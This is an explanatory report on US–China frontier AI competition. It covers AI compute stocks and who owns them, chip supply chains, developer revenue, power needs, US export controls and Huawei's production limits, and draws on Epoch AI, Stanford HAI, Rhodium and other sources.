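# Compute, electricity and race dynamics in frontier AI competition between major powers

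## What is the frontier AI race, and who is in it?

The frontier AI race is the competition to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems and to gain from them commercially or strategically. A few companies, called frontier developers, train models at or near the highest capability so far. Nearly all of them are in the United States and China. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The main Chinese ones are Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu in Chinese sources). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey, counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea, in third place. Companies, rather than universities or governments, produced over 90% of that year's notable models.

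In the sense that matters for safety, a race is a competition in which each party wants to be first, or to avoid being second, enough to change how fast and how carefully it works. Two firms with rival products are racing in this sense only once one of them hurries a release or shortens a test because of the other.

### Compute and where it comes from

ChatGPT, Claude and their competitors run on large language models, which are mathematical functions with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the developer's chips run text through the model, compare its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Leading models have gone through tens of trillions of word fragments this way, over more than 100 days. In later stages of training, the model attempts a programming task or a proof, and the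 training software strengthens whatever led to a correct result. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, computes answers without changing the parameters. A single answer takes little computation, but serving hundreds of millions of users takes a lot, as does running software agents that work on a task for hours.

Compute is the computing capacity that training and inference use. It depends on the number of chips, their type and how long they run. For a training run the sum is:

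operations = chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. A hundred thousand of them, running at 40% of that peak for 90 days, would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations. Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts measure a mix of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total computing power.

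More compute has so far meant more capable models. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve, a power law, as compute grows, provided that the model and its training data grow too. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the error by roughly the same percentage. Models with lower prediction error have also been better at mathematics, coding and reasoning, though no theory guarantees this. The industry wants so many chips because steady improvement requires multiplying compute. The world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100-equivalents by Stanford HAI's count.

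A model's performance depends on its training data as well as on compute. In the same survey, a small open model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, comes close to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Its developers achieved this by pruning, deduplicating and selecting training data. A developer with fewer chips can therefore partly catch up, at least on the abilities those benchmarks measure.

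The chips come out of a long and narrow supply chain that starts with design. Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the world's AI compute, Google and Amazon design much of the rest for themselves, and the Chinese company Huawei holds a small but growing share. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip by printing the circuits onto silicon. Each processor is paired with high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory that sits beside it and delivers data fast enough to keep it busy. Very few firms make this memory at scale. Server makers then assemble the chips into machines for data centres. Most of those machines belong to hyperscalers, the few companies with very large data-centre fleets. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71% of global AI compute at the end of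 2025. To get electricity, a data centre needs a grid connection, meaning the approval and equipment to draw power from the public network. Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, about what New York state uses at its peak.

A shortage at any stage holds up the rest. Processors are useless without memory, and so is a finished data centre without a grid connection. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, that most of the world's advanced chips are made in Taiwan and that efforts to build capacity elsewhere are still at an early stage. China's developers also depend on foreign technology. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* includes a ByteDance vacancy for an engineer to run the company's main inference software on Nvidia's programming tools.

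### Companies against companies, states against states

Companies compete for customers, capital, staff and compute. According to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $105 billion by August 2026. These companies spend most of their money on compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, and its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. At the end of September, it had committed about $895 billion to future purchases and leases, nearly all of them for compute and infrastructure. To help pay for these plans, Anthropic is selling shares to the public. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated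 17 November, lists 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or roughly $58 to $64 billion in total.

This competition fits the strict definition of a race fairly well. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from a line-by-line reading of the prospectus that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI speed up its own development, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at that. This is one person's interpretation of a legal document, but there is other evidence of competitive pressure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on developers everywhere to slow the release of new capabilities, but the company has since released a new model, Opus 5.5. The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* presents the release as an effort to keep pace with OpenAI.

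Chinese companies also race one another. Caixin Global's *China's AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025) describes large internet firms competing for users, with ByteDance's assistant Doubao leading at 172 million monthly users in December 2025. Rising costs led several start-ups to stop building general-purpose models. Zhipu kept building them and lost 2.36 billion yuan on revenue of 191 million yuan in the first half of 2025.

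States compete for economic weight, military advantage and freedom from dependence on a rival. A government can forbid the sale of chips, ease or block the building of power plants, direct public money and buy systems for its armed forces. Its interests can also conflict with those of its own companies. A chip designer gains from every sale to China, while a government that wants to hold China back may not want the sale to happen.

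The two competitions nevertheless drive each other, because companies benefit commercially from rivalry between states and governments use the companies' building programmes to advance national policy. American developers and chip firms have argued in Washington that limits on exports and investment cut the revenue they need to stay at the frontier. *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), an assessment the bank JPMorganChase wrote for its clients, credits this argument with helping to turn the Trump administration towards commercial leadership and away from denying rivals technology. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", combining a company's wish for fewer obstacles with a state's wish to stay ahead. The administration has also pursued faster permits for the energy projects that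 data centres depend on.

In China, the government is linked to AI companies more through ownership. The research firm Rhodium Group estimates that state funds and related institutions supply about a quarter of direct investment in the country's AI industry in 2026, as reported in 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). For chips and servers, state-backed investors supply 47%, and banks, most of them state-owned, supply another 14%. DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable R1 model startled American investors in January 2025, is now partly state-owned, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026).

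### What each government says it wants

U.S. official documents openly describe AI development as a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. The Manhattan Project was the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans; superintelligence would go far beyond that. The commission's recommendations are not binding, but in July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*. Its three priorities are faster innovation at the frontier, more energy and infrastructure, and secure supply chains. Under the plan, private companies would do most of the building.

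The Chinese government has planned for longer and with a different emphasis. In its 2017 AI plan, it aimed for China to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI+" programme of 2025 and the five-year plan for 2026–2030 focus more on using AI than on advancing its frontier. Officials want to spread AI through the economy, science and public administration, use it to upgrade industry, and make the country self-reliant in chips and computing power. They also prioritise "embodied intelligence", meaning AI in robots and other machines.

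According to JPMorganChase, the United States is betting that the best model will bring a strategic advantage others cannot match, while China is betting that wide adoption, cheap open models and exports of whole technology systems will matter more. USCC, the commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, has since come to a similar view of China. *Two Loops* (2026), by its analysts, describes China as having a fundamentally different theory of how a country wins at AI, but leaves open whether Beijing chose this approach or adopted it out of necessity. Fortune (2026) leans towards necessity, because Chinese companies have less capital, fewer advanced chips and less profit to draw on at home.

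If China's emphasis on adopting AI is a real preference, then the American and Chinese governments are partly pursuing different goals, and an American slowdown would not necessarily give China what it wants most. If the emphasis is an adaptation to scarce chips, China's developers could turn towards the frontier as soon as they had the compute. The public record does not settle which explanation is right. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it means to reach superintelligence first. They also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Public statements are weak evidence of what a government or a company plans in private.

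### Whether there is a race at all

Some scholars think the race is largely a self-fulfilling story. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race can push people to cut corners on safety and governance even before any real race exists. In a later chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh examines the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance, and concludes that it "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

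Rendall and colleagues, who argue against racing, add evidence for this view. Neither country has imposed anything like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and in past arms competitions, groups with inside information and a narrow interest sometimes exaggerated a foreign threat. Washington has also repeatedly loosened its export controls, for instance by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chip to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if it believed that a few months' lead would decide the century. A race could still develop, because Chinese leaders may feel that they have to race if they conclude that the United States is racing for a decisive advantage.

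Both spending and policy show that the contest is real. Rhodium estimates that Chinese companies will invest 932 billion yuan, about $139 billion, in AI infrastructure in 2026, more than twice the previous year's figure. It estimates American data-centre investment at about $800 billion, though the two categories do not match exactly. The spending is straining Chinese companies' finances. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 to minus 16 billion a year later. Each government has also restricted the other's access to parts of the supply chain, with the United States restricting chips and China restricting critical minerals.

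Spending on this scale proves rivalry, but it does not show what the rivals are after, because a company that expects to sell cloud services to factories buys the same chips as one that hopes to build a superintelligence. The race between companies is real, and so is a broader contest between the United States and China over technology, industry and military strength. There is much less evidence that the two states are racing to AGI, even on the American side. According to JPMorganChase, the Biden administration leaned towards restrictions because it thought AGI possible and feared irreversible consequences if China got there first, whereas American policy under Trump no longer rests on any single assumption of that kind.

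### Who earns what

Revenue gives a rough idea of how far each side can pay for its own race. In a report of 6 October 2026, Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI developers earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The journalist 张, in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, lists the estimates by company:

| Developer | Annualised revenue, US$ billion |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 65 |
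| OpenAI | about 40 |
| ByteDance | about 4 |
| Alibaba | about 2.4 |
| Z.ai | about 1.8 |
| Moonshot | about 1 |
| DeepSeek | about 1 |
| MiniMax | about 0.8 |

Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's income times twelve, so it overstates what a fast-growing company earned over the year. Anthropic's figure is consistent with the $16.96 billion it reported for the third quarter, or about $68 billion a year. The Chinese figures are less certain. Rhodium put DeepSeek at $500 million in September, half of Epoch's number. The entries for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover the sale of access to models and leave out much of what AI earns for their other businesses. Alibaba reported $1.8 billion from AI-related products in the second quarter of 2026, which at a yearly rate is about three times its entry in the table. Even so, no plausible correction of this kind would close a tenfold gap.

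Low prices explain part of the revenue gap. Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026) puts the cost of a typical task at $0.04 to $0.50 with a Chinese model and $2 to $4 with Anthropic's Claude. Open weights explain another part, because most Chinese developers publish their models' parameters and anyone with enough hardware can sell access to them. When Z.ai released GLM 5.3 Flash in August 2026, twelve competitors were selling it within a day. Over 20 days, Z.ai's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, fell from 88% to 22%. DeepSeek receives an estimated 8% of what customers spend on its models.

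Revenue is therefore a poor measure of use. Chinese models handle 46.4% of the text that passes through OpenRouter and American models 35.7%, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026), while Anthropic alone takes more than half of the money with 14.8% of the volume. OpenRouter's customers are developers who compare prices, and they may not resemble the wider market. Still, the pattern is consistent with Chinese companies leading in adoption and American companies in revenue.

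Income matters more in the frontier race because it buys compute. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* covers the three developers with usable accounts, Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. Each spent more on compute than on everything else combined, and their total expenses were two to three times their revenue. Investors covered the difference for all three. But Anthropic now spends almost as much on compute in one quarter as the six Chinese developers take in over a year. Alibaba and ByteDance can use profits from their other businesses. The smaller Chinese companies depend on the state and on the stock market, which Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium study, calls historically not an easy bet in China.

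### The questions to test

The argument over how to handle the race depends on questions that evidence can at least partly answer. Chips appear to limit China, and electricity may come to limit the United States. How tight those limits are and how long they last determine whether the American lead grows or shrinks.

The value of a lead is also unclear. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard because a country well ahead can give up part of its lead to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a country in that position would choose to do so, or that China would stand by while the United States pulled ahead. Both points depend partly on the size of the lead in months.

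Racing also raises the questions of whether developers invest less in safety when a rival draws close, whether any of them can pause alone, and whether the public and its representatives still have time to deliberate and decide.

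## How much AI compute does each power have?

Companies rarely publish how many AI chips they own, so analysts estimate the totals from chipmakers' sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the world total at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The five American hyperscalers owned 71%, up from 63% at the start of 2024, while Chinese companies owned just over 5%. Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, nearly five times as much as all Chinese companies combined.

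Stanford HAI's lower total of 17.1 million also comes from Epoch AI's data. Stanford HAI's series grows by 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025 but only 0.5 million in the fourth, so the fourth-quarter data were probably incomplete.

### From chips sold to chips owned

Epoch AI estimates how many chips of each type Nvidia has sold by dividing the company's reported data-centre revenue by average chip prices. To convert different chips into H100-equivalents, it compares each type's peak rate of 8-bit operations, a fast and low-precision kind of arithmetic, with the H100's. The peak rate of Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

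Assigning the chips to owners takes more guesswork. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Nvidia discloses that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each one buys. Analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated the split, and Epoch AI checks their figures against each company's capital spending. The analysts attributed about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024 to Meta. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Meta would have spent a smaller part of its budget on Nvidia during an AI building boom. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%. It puts Microsoft at 21% and Amazon and Google at about 9% each.

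The chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves count toward those companies' totals. China's total consists of the chips that Nvidia and AMD sold to Chinese customers, mostly models designed to comply with American export rules, plus everything Huawei is thought to have shipped. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei sold its whole output in China.

The vendors' revenue, the large customers' combined share and total capital spending are disclosed, but the split between companies and the entire figure for China are estimates. For example, the estimate for Google's own chips is almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

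Chips are also counted by owner, rather than by user or location. The chips OpenAI rents are listed under Microsoft, Oracle and other cloud companies, and an American company's data centre in Norway counts as American.

### Why China's share runs from 5% to 14%

Older estimates of national shares come from lists of known computing clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study by researchers at Georgetown, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, gave the United States about 75% of the computing performance it found. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, a chart of a later version of the list, gives the United States 77.6% and China 10.8%. The chart covers only the 482 of 786 clusters with a confirmed location and speed. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's cluster data up to July 2025, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they include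 only verified systems. Yet China's share on these lists is twice its share in the ownership count. Nobody knows what fraction of each country's clusters the lists contain, so the shares could be too high or too low.

Counting data centres is an even worse way to compare compute, because a small server hall counts as much as a giant campus. By this count, the United States has 5,427 and China has 449, fewer than Germany.

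In October 2026 Epoch AI added a count by location, based on customs records and Chinese production. Its *AI chips* reports that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Chinese figure may be higher than in the ownership count partly because import records can include smuggled hardware, which the ownership count puts in a separate category. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median estimate would raise China's share in the ownership count from 5% to between 8 and 9%.

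Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which American rules generally allow. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds up every route:

- about 904,000 H100-equivalents made in China, including some 200,000 from makers smaller than Huawei
- about 460,000 imported legally
- about 452,000 smuggled
- about 1,026,000 rented abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia

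The sum is about 2.8 million, or 14% of the world total, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk analyst instead estimated the compute needed to train China's models and serve them to users, and got nearly the same number. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk claims only to be right within an order of magnitude.

The 14% measures access. Some of the rented chips belong to American companies and are already counted as theirs in the ownership shares, so the two sets of shares cannot be added together. Access matters more for what Chinese developers can build this year, while ownership and location are more relevant to what they would keep if Washington closed the rental route. The American advantage is large on any of these counts, with even the top of ChinaTalk's range slightly below Google's fleet.

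### Five percent of compute, eleven percent of power

Some analysts measure compute in gigawatts, and China then looks bigger. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future in AI, takes Epoch AI's ownership data and finds that China holds about 5% of the world's AI compute in H100-equivalents but about 11% in gigawatts. Dividing one share by the other gives the power that Chinese-held chips need per unit of computing, relative to the world average:

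11% of power ÷ 5% of compute = 2.2

Compared with everyone else's chips, rather than with an average that includes China's own, the ratio is about 2.35.

The calculation assumes that both shares cover the same chips on the same date. It uses each chip's rated maximum power rather than metered consumption, so it treats all chips as running equally hard. Its weakest assumption is that peak 8-bit speed fairly measures useful work. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the contemporary H200 but high memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at serving users. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Part of the 2.2 therefore reflects the unit of measurement, and China's inference capacity is probably larger than 5% suggests.

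As a rough check, estimates for two individual sites support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts for its computing equipment, or about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about 510,000 on 590 megawatts in March 2026, or 864 per megawatt. Huawei's site therefore needs 1.8 times as much power for the same nominal computing.

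### Who uses the chips

Frontier developers do not use most of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five of them used for research, training and inference in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, median | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | disclosed power capacity, converted to chips |
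| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | estimated part of Google's fleet |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | reported spending, known sites, a rival's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | estimated part of Meta's fleet |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | estimated data-centre capacity |

Of the five, only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The ranking of the top two is uncertain because their intervals overlap almost entirely.

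The medians add up to 6.1 million. Four months earlier, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) had estimated that the five probably used less than half of the chips in operation. The share depends on how quickly buyers install the chips they receive. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 and the five used 38% of them. If it takes two quarters, 12 million were running and the share was 51%. The cloud company CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in early 2025 and "within weeks" by the end of the year, which suggests the lower share is closer. Most of the other chips probably run recommendation systems for advertising and social media, image and video models, scientific work and the models of smaller developers.

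For now, the leading AI companies can increase their compute faster than the world's stock of chips grows by taking a larger share of it. For example, Anthropic has agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

This room runs out quickly. Epoch AI's illustration gives OpenAI and Anthropic together 20% of the world's compute and lets them quadruple theirs each year while the stock triples:

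share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

The two companies reach 40% after about two and a half years and 80% after about five. But the stock may be growing more slowly than these estimates assume. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock grew at that rate, the two companies would reach 80% in about three years, around the end of 2028. Growth at Google, Meta or the Chinese developers would bring the limit sooner.

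### When money becomes the limit

Once the leading developers use most of the chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so sustaining fourfold annual growth would require spending to roughly triple every year (4 ÷ 1.3). Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, a round figure that Epoch AI uses, spending would reach about $3 trillion in 2028 and more than $9 trillion in 2029. One trillion dollars is almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI began to accelerate the economy dramatically. Otherwise, progress would still continue, since even flat spending adds chips every year and developers keep finding better methods.

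*American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, argues that chip production has become a tighter limit than money, because new factories take years to build. Extra money therefore mostly raises prices, and the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30% by May 2026. But the financial limit is not far off. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the five hyperscalers' combined capital spending was on track in June to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw down savings to keep building at the same rate.

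In 2025 Microsoft spent about $110 billion on capital expenditure, Google $90 billion, Meta $72 billion and Oracle $35 billion. Amazon spent more than any of them, but a large minority of its budget goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure. In May the hyperscalers' guidance implied that spending would grow by around 70% again in 2026. At that rate the four companies other than Amazon would spend about $520 billion this year. Rhodium's national estimates, in the table below, put American investment at nearly six times China's.

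Computing power also seems to cost more in China. Huawei's Horinger site cost an estimated $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, while racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips typically cost less than $20,000 per H100-equivalent. The rack price excludes buildings and power, which would have to cost three times as much as the racks to close the gap.

### Europe, the Gulf and everyone else

The rest of the world has a small share of today's compute but plans to add much more. The measures in the table are not exactly comparable, and nearly every entry is an estimate or an announcement. The 2031 shares are Europe 2031's forecasts, measured in gigawatts.

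| Region | Share of AI compute now | Investment in 2026 | Announced or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% by location | about $800 billion | a little under 70% in 2031 |
| China | just over 5% by ownership; about 10% by location; about 11% in gigawatts | about $139 billion | about 15% in 2031 |
| Europe | about 5% | no comparable figure | about 2 GW by the end of 2026, 21 GW by 2031; just over 5% in 2031 |
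| Gulf states | no separate estimate | no comparable figure | UAE 5 GW, Saudi Arabia 3.5 GW |
| India, South Korea, Canada, Brazil | no separate estimate | no comparable figure | 5 GW, 4 GW, 3.6 GW and 2.5 GW |

Europe would have to build about ten times its 2026 capacity by 2031 to keep its present share. Europe 2031 forecasts a combined share of about 11% for the Gulf states and the other countries outside the United States, China and Europe. This forecast assumes that most announced projects go ahead, although Europe 2031 rates the largest ones outside the United States and Europe as riskier. In April 2026 Epoch AI warned that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, following the war in Iran, could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

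Many governments now promote national computing projects, which Nvidia markets as "sovereign AI". These projects accounted for about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Companies appear to own most of this hardware, so a government that wants to use it has to rent, regulate or requisition it.

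## What have chip export controls done to China's AI developers?

Since October 2022 the United States has limited the AI chips that Chinese companies can buy and the equipment they can use to make their own. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes these export controls. The US government has tightened and loosened them several times, and since 2025 the Chinese government has also kept some American chips out.

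### From the first rules to the H20

The US rules of 7 October 2022 required a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the tools for making them. Whether a chip needed a licence depended partly on how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia therefore sold China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips.

BIS closed this gap on 17 October 2023. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), it replaced connection speed with performance density (computing power per unit of chip area) as a criterion for restricting chips. It also restricted more kinds of chipmaking equipment and extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop firms there from passing chips on to China. Nvidia responded with the slower H20.

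The next large step, on 2 December 2024, targeted high-bandwidth memory. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) lists new controls on this memory and on chipmaking tools, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also applied to more goods made outside the United States. The wider reach matters because the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Chinese firms had prepared for the controls by stockpiling about 13 million memory stacks in the last months of 2024, Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) estimates. Huawei had also bought some $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* set out further checks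 for chip factories and packaging firms.

In April 2025 the Trump administration banned sales of the H20 to China, then reversed the ban in July. But China's internet regulator raised concerns about "backdoors" in the chip, and in August Nvidia told some suppliers to halt production, according to Quartz's *Nvidia reportedly paused production on H20 chip for China*.

### Licensed chips that mostly did not arrive

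In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much stronger chip. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming refusal and began judging each application individually. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half of what the seller shipped to American customers, a third party had to test the chips in the United States, and the government collected a 25% tariff.

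BIS measures chips by total processing performance, or TPP. This is the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. The new policy covered chips below 21,000 TPP, according to Forkast, which admits the H200 but not Nvidia's newer B300:

H200: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

B300: 13,500 × 4 = 54,000

Chinese officials told some companies that they would approve purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). Washington licensed ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 of the chips each. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) reports that the companies held off buying after guidance from Beijing.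 In July, a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China. In August, Beijing allowed the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong have about two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, but gave no reason.

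Beijing has gone further with projects it helps fund. Reuters reported in November 2025, citing unnamed sources, that new data centres with any state funding must use only Chinese AI chips, and that regulators had told projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* describes pressure to meet up to 80% of Chinese demand from domestic suppliers.

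### Why Huawei cannot replace Nvidia

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, increasingly relies on SMIC, the country's most advanced chip manufacturer, to make its Ascend processors. The best factories elsewhere print circuits using machines that emit extreme ultraviolet light, whose short wavelength can draw very fine lines. Export controls keep those machines out of China, so SMIC uses older equipment and prints a single layer in several passes, which takes longer, costs more and creates more chances for error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly this twofold advantage until 2030.

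Large chips make the manufacturing problem worse. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of working chips, called the yield, drops exponentially with chip area. Epoch AI's example is a phone processor of 137 square millimetres with an assumed yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, an 800-square-millimetre AI processor would have a yield of:

0.70^(800 ÷ 137) ≈ 12%

Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, combined two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each. Its successor, the 950, uses two of about 400. On the same assumption, the smaller pieces would raise the yield from 18% to 35%, though SMIC's actual yields are not public. The smaller pieces also limit the chip's speed, and the 950 performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the four-year-old H100.

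Fabrication limits how good each Ascend is more than how many Huawei can make. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, while millions of Ascend processors a month would need at most 20,000. The number of chips depends on high-bandwidth memory. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce it in quantity, and a smaller company, XMC, makes about a tenth as much in Epoch AI's model. Huawei has therefore built its 2026 production around whatever memory it can get:

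| Chip | Estimated units, 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower conventional memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign high-bandwidth memory, mainly from the stockpile |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. It calls its smuggling figures highly speculative because it infers them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

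Software is a further obstacle, because most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools, and Huawei's equivalent is years behind. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by linking far more of them into one system, which uses more electricity. It plans to connect 8,192 this year, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack, but it has not published measurements of how well data moves across so large a system.

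### Less than 4% of Nvidia's output

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips and Nvidia will sell 5.9 million AI chips. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so the gap in computing power is far wider, with Huawei's output equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% across the range of estimates. These figures probably overstate Huawei's relative computing power, because its software leaves more of each chip idle.

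Epoch AI also forecasts that Huawei could make about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. This should not be read as a fall from 4%, because the forecast counts only chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. It leaves out the stockpile, smuggling and the slower memory in the 950PR. Measured that way, Huawei is already nearly 200 times behind in 2026, or at about 0.5%, and its share doubles by 2028. Two ratios make up the gap, Nvidia's advantage in usable memory and its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of that memory:

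2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

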